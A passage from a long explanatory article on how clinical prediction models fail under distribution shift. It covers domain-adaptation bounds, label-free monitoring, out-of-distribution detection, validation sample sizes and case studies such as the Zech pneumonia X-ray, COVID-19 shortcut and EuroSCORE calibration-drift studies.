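| Bound on clinic error | 58.5% | 70.5% |
| True clinic error | 12.5% | 42.5% |

The proof starts at the clinic, where the model can be wrong only about patients for whom it disagrees with the best joint rule or for whom that rule is itself wrong. Their rate of disagreement at the clinic is at most their rate at the hospital plus ½d, and at the hospital they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding up these rates gives the bound.

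The designers can measure the first two rows of the table before the clinic confirms any diagnoses, and those rows are the same in both worlds. Calculating λ, however, required the clinic's infection rates. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that λ cannot generally be estimated without outcomes from the new setting, and that in the worst case no bound can avoid it. His result removes the separate source-error term for models trained in a particular way, but λ remains. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) raises a similar objection to earlier bounds that contain an explicit term for changed outcomes, and derives a new bound. Under any formula, an estimate that uses no outcomes from the clinic must be the same in both worlds.

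The bound is too weak to be of practical use, since a hospital that learned only that the error was below 58.5% could not decide anything with it. λ also reflects more than how far the two settings disagree about outcomes. In the unchanged world they do not disagree at all, but λ is still 20.5% because no rule based on this marker is very accurate. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a version with a term for the disagreement alone, which would be zero in the unchanged world, but calculating that term also requires outcomes from the clinic.

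They expected that disagreement to be small in practice. One of their examples was a spam filter that is given to a new user, and people mostly agree about what spam is. That expectation is less safe in medicine, where a new treatment can change what the same test result implies.

Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that a stable relation between inputs and outcomes is not enough to guarantee successful learning without outcomes from the target. Learning can still fail unless the inputs are also similar and some rule in the family does well in both settings. This difficulty is not apparent when the input is a yes-or-no marker, because the hospital has seen both values many times, but with X-rays every image from the clinic may differ from every training image, for example after a change of scanner. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness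 of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions the number of samples needed grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those samples can be inputs from the new site without outcomes.

### What inputs from the new site can reveal

Unlabelled data are usually the first data a new site can supply, and with enough of them designers can detect covariate shift. The increase from 20% to 50% in the share of patients with a raised marker would be obvious within days.

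The size of a shift in the inputs does not show how much harm it does. In the unchanged world, the model is wrong about 20% of patients with a raised marker and 5% of those with a normal one. If the share of raised markers goes from 20% to 30%, the error rises from 8% to 9.5%. If it goes from 20% to 10%, the error falls to 6.5%. The two shifts are equally large, and one of them is an improvement. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give the general formula:

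loss of accuracy = average over source patients of (r − 1) × (1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right)

Here r is how many times more common that combination of inputs and outcome is at the new site. Only patients the model gets wrong add to the loss, so a shift does harm to the extent that it makes such patients more common. But r depends on outcomes as well as inputs, so calculating the loss from inputs alone requires a further assumption.

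Designers can estimate a change in prevalence from unlabelled data if they assume that nothing else has changed. At the hospital, the marker was raised in 80% of infected patients and 5% of the others. If the clinic's infection rate is p, the share of raised markers there should be 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p). Setting this equal to the observed share, 0.5, gives p = 60%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes an estimator for this purpose. The estimate can be wrong if something else has changed. The formula gives 60% in both the unchanged world and the drug world, where the true infection rates are 42.5% and 12.5%.

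*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that no function of the inputs can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. When the paper's monitoring software was tested on simulated shifts of this kind, none of the measures it tracked changed at all. The proposal for digital health therefore uses outcomes to test for concept shift.

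In practice, concept shifts often come with some change in the inputs. If the model also received each patient's list of medicines, the new drug would appear there, and a monitor could flag it. The clinic would then know that something had changed, but not whether a raised marker still meant infection.

Some designers use unlabelled data to process the inputs until those from the two sites look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the processed inputs match and the error at the original site is low, but the model still fails at the new site. This could happen if the clinic's markers were high because more of its patients had the infection. A correction that lowered every reading until the two averages matched would then hide real infections.

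### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A hospital may care more about how accurate a model now is than about what has shifted. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that the accuracy of an arbitrary model can be worked out from labelled source data and unlabelled data from the new site only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible relation between inputs and outcomes at that site. A designer who knew that relation could also work out the best possible predictor, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding that predictor.

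Their example contrasts covariate shift with prevalence shift, and the infection model can illustrate the difference. Suppose an outbreak leaves 600 of every 1,000 clinic patients infected, and the marker responds to infection as it did at the hospital. Then 480 infected and 20 uninfected patients have a raised marker, again 500 in total.

If designers assume covariate shift, they reweight the hospital's errors by how much more common each marker result has become. Raised markers are 2.5 times as common and normal ones 0.625 times as common, so the 40 false alarms become 100 and the 40 missed infections become 25, which gives an error rate of 12.5%. If designers assume prevalence shift, they reweight by outcome instead. Patients with infections are 3 times as common and patients without them half as common, so the 40 missed infections become 120 and the 40 false alarms become 20, which gives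 an error rate of 14%. Both calculations use the same data, and each is correct if its assumption holds.

The two totals are close, but a doctor who relied on a normal marker would notice the difference. Among patients the model does not flag, 5% have the infection under covariate shift and 24% have it in the outbreak.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method. It uses labelled source data to find a confidence threshold where the share of patients below it equals the model's known error rate. It then estimates the error at a new site as the share of new patients who fall below that threshold. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Such estimates can still be useful, but the impossibility result means that every method works only when the shift suits it, and Garg and colleagues say that theirs must fail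 on some shifts.

More recent monitors come with proofs. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) compare a model's predictions with those of many slightly altered versions of it. The monitor raises an alarm if the versions disagree with the model more on new patients than on familiar ones. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it catches harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and about how outcomes depend on inputs. In the infection example, such a monitor would receive the same inputs in the drug world as in the unchanged world, so it could not respond to the difference.

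*When to Trust a PFN* describes a monitor for a class of models that work on tables of data. The monitor briefly retrains the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch of cases while staying correct on known ones, and treats the batch as unfamiliar if this is unusually easy. If it is calibrated on 99 familiar batches and set to a 5% alarm rate, it is guaranteed to flag at most 6% of further familiar batches. Its guarantee of detecting a shift covers only extreme shifts, and Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues report that the condition for this guarantee was not met on any of the ten datasets where they checked. Such monitors commonly have a weaker guarantee for detection than for false alarms, because designers can measure false alarms on data they already have, while the detection rate depends on shifts that have not happened yet.

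### Recognising an unfamiliar patient

A more modest aim is for the system to recognise individual patients unlike those in its training data and abstain. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when a program can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. They considered unfamiliar cases that belong to none of the categories in the training data, such as patients with a disease the model has never seen. They call the task learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best possible performance as its training data grow, whichever unfamiliar cases it meets within a given range of possibilities.

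Fang and colleagues proved that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable in general if they can overlap with familiar ones. For example, a patient with a new disease may have exactly the same test results as one with a known disease. The task can be unlearnable even when the two kinds of input never overlap. In that case, a standard type of neural network can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The task is learnable under some conditions, for instance when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

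Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that designers can't always train a detector to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, even if the two kinds don't overlap. This holds even if the designers may use any detector and need not know in advance how many examples it will take, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between the two kinds. The task becomes learnable if there is a minimum gap between them, or if they don't overlap and either kind is spread smoothly enough. To fix the number of examples in advance, the designers also need a limit on how widely the familiar inputs range.

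So the theory is most favorable to detectors in the easiest cases. A knee X-ray sent by mistake to a chest model probably lies well beyond any gap, but a chest X-ray from a patient with a new kind of pneumonia may not. In the drug example, even a perfect detector would raise no alarm, because each patient has an ordinary marker result that the hospital had seen hundreds of times.

### How much a test can exclude

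The limits so far concern settings that the designers have not tested. Within the validated context there is a simpler one, the number of patients. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on n patients drawn at random from some group. If its true failure rate in that group is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

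The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Patients with no failures | 3/n | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A subgroup that makes up 6% of a 1,000-patient test set has 60 members. If the model gets all 60 right, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate in that subgroup is just under 5%. The more common two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of 6%, so it does not rule out a 5% failure rate. A single failure among the 60 raises the one-sided limit to 7.7%.

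The uncertainty is greater for missed diagnoses, because only patients with the disease count. If 6 of the 60 patients have it and the model finds all 6, it could still be missing up to 39% of such cases.

Han and colleagues use similar arithmetic for their lists of possible diagnoses. Suppose the list must include the right diagnosis for at least 95% of patients with each disease, and the designers want 95% confidence that this holds for all the diseases at once. By their formula, a system that covers two diseases needs at least 86 confirmed patients per disease, and one that covers ten needs at least 117. If a disease has fewer, their method puts it on every patient's list, so it is never left off, but the doctor learns nothing from seeing it there. These are the minimums for getting any usable cut-off. Placing a cut-off twice as precisely takes about four times as many patients.

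These limits hold only for patients like those tested. Finding no failures among 3,000 hospital patients would put no limit on the failure rate at the clinic.

### Stating in advance what may change

The impossibility results apply when almost anything may differ between the two settings. Designers who can rule out some differences can often prove something useful, because each assumption reduces the number of possibilities that fit the data, as Han and colleagues point out.

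Adarsh Subbaswamy and Suchi Saria, who study machine learning in health care, have proposed using causal diagrams for this. Designers draw an arrow from each cause to its effect and mark the mechanisms that may vary between sites. They then look for a set of predictors whose relation to the outcome does not depend on the marked mechanisms. In the infection example, infection and the drug both raise the marker, and doctors' prescribing varies between sites. The marker alone is an unstable predictor because how strongly it suggests infection depends on how many patients take the drug. Adding a record of whether the patient takes the drug makes the prediction stable, as long as only prescribing varies and doctors do not choose who gets the drug based on signs of infection.

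This is useful because it shows the designers which variable to record, but they still need the data. The hospital had no patients on the drug, so its records cannot show what a raised marker means in someone who takes it. The team would have to find a site that prescribes the drug, or have the model abstain for those patients.

The diagram also has to be correct. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) shows that labelled source data and unlabelled target data are generally not enough to identify which features keep a stable relation to the outcome. In its example, either of two features could be the stable one, and only outcomes from the new site would show which. Designers who have outcomes from several hospitals can at least check whether a relation held at all of them.

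Common advice about which information is unstable can also be wrong. Hospitals differ in when staff examine patients and which tests they order, and designers often discard these patterns in the hope that the model will work better elsewhere. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) instead built a network that predicts survival together with the time until the next observation and which of 21 laboratory tests are missing. They trained it on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and tested it on weekend admissions. It handled the change better than models that ignored the testing patterns. Weekends are a mild shift compared with a move to another country, but the result shows that dropping a changeable input is not necessarily safer.

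In worst-case methods, the designers state a range of possible shifts, then calculate the largest error anywhere in that range or train the model to reduce it. For the infection model, they might assume that at most half of a site's patients have a raised marker, that at least 60% of those patients have the infection, and that at most 10% of the others do. The largest possible error is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. The unchanged world is within this range, and its error of 12.5% is well below the limit. In the drug world, only 20% of patients with a raised marker have the infection, so it falls outside the range, and its error of 42.5% exceeds the limit. The designers could widen the range to include the drug world, but the guarantee would then allow an error of at least 42.5%, and few hospitals would buy a model with such a weak guarantee.

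Both approaches replace an unknown limit with a written assumption that somebody has to check. The designers cannot check it for a clinic they have never visited. If they thought to ask, the clinic's pharmacist could tell them within minutes whether patients there take the drug. Checking that at least 60% of patients with a raised marker have the infection takes more work, but not much. If the clinic established whether 25 randomly chosen patients with a raised marker had the infection, and 20 did, it could reject any figure below 60% with 95% confidence.

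A clinic can often find these diagnoses in its existing records before it uses the model. This check does not work if the model will change how patients are treated, as the pneumonia models would have. It also applies only to the clinic as it was when the records were made. If its doctors start to prescribe the drug a year later, the assumption fails, and someone has to know that the model depended on it.

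## Comparisons across hospitals, patient groups and years

A clinic that checks a model against its own past diagnoses is doing a small external validation. Researchers do the same on a larger scale, with records from other hospitals, other patient groups or later years. This costs far less than a trial because the data already exist and no patient's care changes.

Even so, most research teams have skipped external validation. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of imaging AI included it. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) covers 177 studies of models that combine several kinds of data, such as scans and laboratory results. Researchers checked the claimed improvement on outside data in 44 of these studies (25%). The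 two reviews cover different fields, so they don't show whether external validation is becoming more common.

### Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American sources, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. They tested each network on new X-rays from its own source, on X-rays from the other source, and on 3,807 X-rays from hospitals in Indiana. These are the AUCs:

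| Training data | New X-rays, same source | The other source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The two drops between NIH and Mount Sinai and the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 were larger than chance would readily explain. The other two drops were small, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the NIH network's AUC at Indiana ran from 0.64 to 0.81, so the test could easily have missed a serious decline.

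The network trained on pooled data from two hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Those two scores are about the same as those of the networks trained on one source, so the 0.931 is not evidence that pooling makes a much better model. The pooled score was higher because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH. In the pooled test set, more than nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of those without it came from NIH. The AUC is based on comparing each X-ray that shows pneumonia with each one that doesn't, so most of the comparisons were between a Mount Sinai patient and an NIH patient. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861.

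The network could apply something like this rule only if it could detect where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to classify images by source, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

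They then tested whether a difference in pneumonia rates was enough to make a network use the hospital as a shortcut. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both sources had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The larger difference in pneumonia rates therefore improved the internal test result but made the network perform worse elsewhere.

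This experiment explains the pooled network well, but not why the network trained only on Mount Sinai images did worse on NIH images. The Mount Sinai patients were 16 years older on average, and most of their X-rays came from portable machines used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also used a looser standard than elsewhere, counting pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a different definition of pneumonia.

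### COVID-19 detectors and shortcuts that travel

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different collections, so any difference between the collections matched the diagnosis exactly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such a detector, using positive images largely from figures in scientific papers and negative images from a single American hospital. They trained a second detector on images from one region, where the positive and negative collections came from more similar sources.

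Both detectors had AUCs of about 0.99 on new images from their own sources. When the team tested each detector on the other's data, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the detectors lost about half of their apparent advantage over guessing.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the problem. It also occurred in simpler models, and it remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in how the collections defined a positive case was not the main cause. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image changed the detector's output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

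A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This suggests that careful collection can remove some shortcuts, although the study checked only for those involving sharpness and contrast.

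An external test can also miss a shortcut that works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues give the example of a model that infers a patient's sex from an X-ray. If men are more likely to test positive at both hospitals, the model gains accuracy at both without detecting any disease. Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a model learns to detect the chest tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Such a model would pass external validation wherever doctors use chest tubes, but would miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

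A team can sometimes discover, without outside data, that a model relies on a shortcut. Van Calster and colleagues describe a hip fracture model that had an AUC of 0.78 on its test set. When researchers matched patients by age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. This check required someone to suspect that the scanner mattered and the hospital to have recorded which one it used.

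### Ranking that lasts and risks that drift

In a 2017 study summarised by Van Calster and colleagues, Davis and colleagues used several methods, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, to predict which hospital patients would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They trained the models on 2003 records from American veterans' hospitals, then tested them on patients admitted in each later year up to 2012. The AUCs stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7% would have overestimated the average risk by 24% by the end.

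The drift was larger for EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. Researchers applied it to 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland:

| | Average predicted risk | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% |

The predicted risk rose because surgeons were operating on older patients, more of whom had recently had a heart attack. But the death rate fell, and the researchers pointed to improvements in anaesthetic, surgical and postoperative care. Covariate shift and concept shift had occurred together. The AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the model going from predicting 1.4 deaths for each real one to predicting 2.7.

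Calibration can also fail between hospitals while ranking holds up. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports on a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioactive iodine. At a second hospital its AUC was still close to 0.90, but only 61% as many patients had the outcome as the model predicted. Its calibration slope was 0.304. The slope, b, comes from fitting

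log-odds of the outcome = a + b × (log-odds the model predicted)

to the new patients. With perfect calibration, a is 0 and b is 1. A slope of 0.304 means that if the model gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the real odds differ by a factor of 10^0.304, or about two. The ranking is right but the risks are far too extreme.

This failure is serious for a doctor who treats every patient whose predicted risk is above 10%, but it is easier to repair than a loss of ranking ability. The hospital can estimate a and b from its own patients and convert each prediction without changing the rest of the model. A model that has lost its ability to rank patients by risk needs new training or new inputs.

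Some evidence suggests that simple models drift less. According to *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a study of hospital readmissions found that logistic regression kept a slope of about 1 in later periods, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for models made of decision trees. But the logistic regression in Davis's study drifted too, so simple models still need to be checked.

### Schizophrenia: failed transfer or too many variables?

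In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from five drug trials to predict which patients with schizophrenia would have few remaining symptoms after four weeks. Their models used 217 variables for each of the 1,513 patients who had the necessary data. The team measured balanced accuracy, here the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5.

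| Test patients | Average balanced accuracy | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for fitting | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from one other trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| One trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The trials used the same symptom scale and followed strict protocols, which should have made transfer easier. Chekroud and colleagues offered three possible causes of the failure: the patients differed too much between trials, the data lacked the right information or enough patients, or outcomes depended on details of each trial.

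Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues argued in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025) that the number of variables was enough to explain the result, because a model with 217 variables and at most 1,414 training patients can pick up many chance patterns. They mixed patients from 18 trials in the same archive before dividing them into training and test sets, so differences between trials could not explain a poor score. One of Chekroud's two methods scored 0.58 with 33 variables. Adding 184 columns of random numbers lowered its score to 0.54, the same score Chekroud's team had reported for unseen trials.

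They also trained a combination of five methods on the 33 variables, using data from 4,384 patients. It scored 0.63 on held-out patients and 0.68 on three further trials not used to build it. When they left out each of the 18 trials in turn, 16 of the 18 scores fell within the range expected if the trials did not differ.

This is a strong reply because it reproduces the failure without any change of setting, but it doesn't prove that differences between trials played no part in the original result. All the trials tested one or both of two closely related drugs, so good transfer among them is weaker evidence that models would transfer to ordinary clinics. Another study, *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, supports the reply with different patients. Its designers built models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode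 of psychosis. When they tested each model on the other group, balanced accuracy for remission was between 63.5% and 65.7%, so the models transferred but still got about a third of patients wrong. A version with only eight or nine variables did about as well.

The dispute affects how to interpret a failed external validation. A low score at a new site may mean that the site lies outside the model's operating bounds, or that the model never worked well anywhere. Comparing it with a score from the original site helps to distinguish these explanations, but the original score should come from held-out data that weren't used to train or tune the model. Chekroud's 0.60 for held-out patients was probably slightly too high, because the team had used the same patients to choose the best of 400 settings.

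### Models that transferred

Several recent kidney-injury models kept much of their accuracy at hospitals other than those where they were developed. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a systematic review, describes a random forest with 20 variables that worked moderately well in five other Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it to local data. A model for intensive care kept an AUC above 0.80 in later years and at another location. In Taiwan, hospitals trained a shared model without pooling patient records, and its AUC at outside hospitals ranged from 0.76 to 0.87.

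The review suggests that a small number of variables and local recalibration mattered more than the type of model. This fits the schizophrenia results, and a plausible reason is that each extra variable is one more thing another hospital may measure differently. But the kidney studies differed in their patients, definitions and methods, and none varied only the number of variables. The experiment with random columns is better evidence about the effect of the number of variables, though it concerns chance patterns more than differences between hospitals.

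The review also cites an earlier one, limited to externally validated models, that found a drop in AUC on outside data. Published successes may also be unrepresentative. Van Calster and colleagues warn that when journals demand an external validation with every new model, designers may report only the setting where the model did well.

### Approved and deployed systems compared with clinicians

The studies so far mostly concern research models. In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) looked for systems that had regulatory approval or were in active clinical use. They screened 296,499 articles published up to January 2024, first with language software and then manually, and found 510 that qualified. They dropped 339 of these for incomplete data, which left 171 studies with 209,772 patients. They then compared the accuracy of the AI and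 clinicians on the same cases. The P value in the table is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

| Studies | AI | Clinicians | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.7% | 77.8% | below 0.001 |
| In-distribution | 82.9% | 77.3% | below 0.001 |
| Out-of-distribution | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | 0.48 |

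So the AI's advantage appeared only near where it was developed, but the definition behind this result is loose. Chen and colleagues call a test in-distribution if it took place in the "same country or city" where designers built the model, and out-of-distribution if it took place in another country or city. A model built in Shanghai and tested in Beijing fits both descriptions. The categories also don't account for differences in scanners, treatments or years, so a test in the same hospital a decade later would count as in-distribution.

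The figures for clinicians are also hard to reconcile. Their overall accuracy, 77.8%, is higher than their accuracy in either the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution studies. That couldn't happen if every study belonged to one of the two groups, so some presumably belonged to neither. The main text doesn't report how many studies were out-of-distribution, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the 74.1%.

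The AI systems' lower score elsewhere does not show that any one system got worse when it was moved. The two groups contain different systems for different diseases, and the systems tested abroad may have had harder tasks. Zech's study avoids this problem by testing the same network at each hospital.

Chen and colleagues take the results for under-represented groups to mean that AI loses its lead there but still roughly matches clinicians, but the data do not establish this. In lower-middle-income countries, clinicians were 5.5 percentage points more accurate than the AI, almost exactly the size of the AI's lead in the in-distribution studies. The difference was not statistically significant because only about eight studies came from such countries. With so few, the AI could be as good as the clinicians or much worse. They also caution that overworked clinicians in poorer settings may set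 a low standard for comparison. That is reasonable in general, but in these figures those clinicians scored higher than clinicians overall.

### What a lower score leaves unknown

When a model does clearly worse on another hospital's records, its designers learn that at least one of its operating bounds lies between the two settings, but not which change mattered. If a third hospital had elderly patients like Mount Sinai's but the equipment and labelling of NIH, the designers could not tell from the first two hospitals' results which of the two AUCs to expect there.

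Part of a drop in performance may also reflect the mix of patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in their original data to 0.64 in data from clinical trials. Trials tend to recruit similar patients, who are harder to rank by risk. After researchers adjusted for this, the median was 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the choice of patients.

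Testing a model at many sites gives a better idea of how it will perform at the next one. Researchers applied one model that predicts COVID-19 deaths to 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. From the spread of results they calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new site's result should fall. The interval was 0.63 to 0.87 for the AUC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths. A hospital adopting the model could therefore find that it predicted about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many. The hospital can see from the interval how large the uncertainty is, but not where in the range its own result will fall.

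An average can hide large differences between datasets. Kelly and colleagues mention a detector of abnormal chest X-rays whose specificity at a fixed threshold ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets. It wrongly flagged 43% of normal X-rays in one dataset and none in another.

Studies of existing records also can't show that a model hurt anyone, because no clinician acted on its predictions. There is little evidence about whether hospitals used the COVID-19 detectors in practice. Imaging Technology News reported that several hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but that it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", since most doctors relied on laboratory tests. A model's score also may not indicate how much harm it would do in use, because doctors might notice a poor model's errors,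 and a model that scored well might still do serious harm by changing treatment for the worse.

### External or repeated local validation

External validation can be useful even if every result is tied to its setting. Van Calster and colleagues, who think nobody should call a model "externally valid", want more external validation, across many sites, so that users know how much performance varies. They also recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a model, and monitoring afterwards.

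In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that designers usually choose external datasets because they are available, and that a good result on one or two of them is weak evidence of how the model will perform at the hospitals that buy it. A model that predicts readmissions depends partly on how a hospital runs, so they would be suspicious if it worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They propose that each hospital test the model on its own past records, then run it in silent mode, where staff record its predictions but don't use them. The model can then be adjusted to the hospital, as Epic said it would do with its sepsis model after criticism. The hospital repeats the test at intervals.

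Local results are more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to use a model, but Zech's study gives a reason to keep external tests as well. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department X-rays from those taken on the wards with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). A model could use differences between the machines as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, and pass every local test until the hospital replaced its equipment. The researchers noticed the difference between the machines only when they looked through the images by hand. Testing at a hospital with other machines would be more likely to expose such a shortcut before the equipment changed.

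Another objection is that many hospitals have too few patients to validate a model themselves. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. At Indiana's rate of pneumonia, a hospital would need nearly 10,000 X-rays to find 100 cases, and someone would have to establish the right diagnosis for each X-ray. At the 6.2% rate of kidney injury among the veterans, it would need about 1,600 admissions. A large hospital may see that many in a few weeks, but a small one could need a year or more, by which time conditions may have changed again. The hospital would also have to repeat the work for every model it uses.

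How much this matters depends on the size of the error the hospital needs to detect. Consider a surgical unit that does 360 heart operations a year. With EuroSCORE's figures from the start of the period, the model would predict about 20 deaths and the unit would have about 15. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, the unit would have 15 or fewer deaths about one year in six, so it could not conclude much. With the figures from the end of the period, the model would predict about 27 deaths and the unit would have about 10. If the model were right, a result that low would occur less than once in a thousand years. A small hospital can therefore detect a large error in the average risk with one year of data, but it will usually miss a moderate one and has little chance of finding an error confined to a rare group of patients.

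Youssef and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that even a small amount of local data can help adapt a model. Their argument is most convincing when the hospital estimates only one or two numbers, such as a and b in the formula above. Retraining a complicated model on a few hundred patients risks the overfitting that Hieronymus and colleagues demonstrated. In 2019, Kelly and colleagues proposed that each healthcare provider keep a local test set that designers never see, with separate local data for adjusting the model. This protects the test from leaks, but it splits an already small number of patients between two datasets.

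Like a test on old records, silent mode cannot show what happens when a model changes treatment, so the Pittsburgh pneumonia models would have passed it. Once staff act on a model, repeated validation becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk of dying, and nurses respond by watching them more closely, so that 10 die instead of 20. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the extra care. In the records, the model appears to have overestimated the risk twofold. If the hospital then recalibrates it to give such patients a 10% risk, but closely monitors only patients above 15%, the next 100 will not get the extra care and 20 of them will die. To avoid this, the hospital needs to record which patients received extra care because of the model, and account for that before recalibrating.

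## Tests that change one condition at a time

Experiments can separate the possible causes of a drop in accuracy, which comparisons between hospitals can't do. Designers take cases with known answers, alter one feature, run the model again and compare the outputs. This is one of the few ways to look for a model's operating limits before any hospital uses it.

### Identical training, different models

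D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* why such experiments are needed in addition to the usual test on held-out data from the original source. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on that test. Those models may behave very differently elsewhere.

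The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. In an invented example, β = 1.2 with D = 1 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the early counts equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is about 1.5% with the first pair and 30% with the second. In D'Amour's simulations, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value at which the fitting started.

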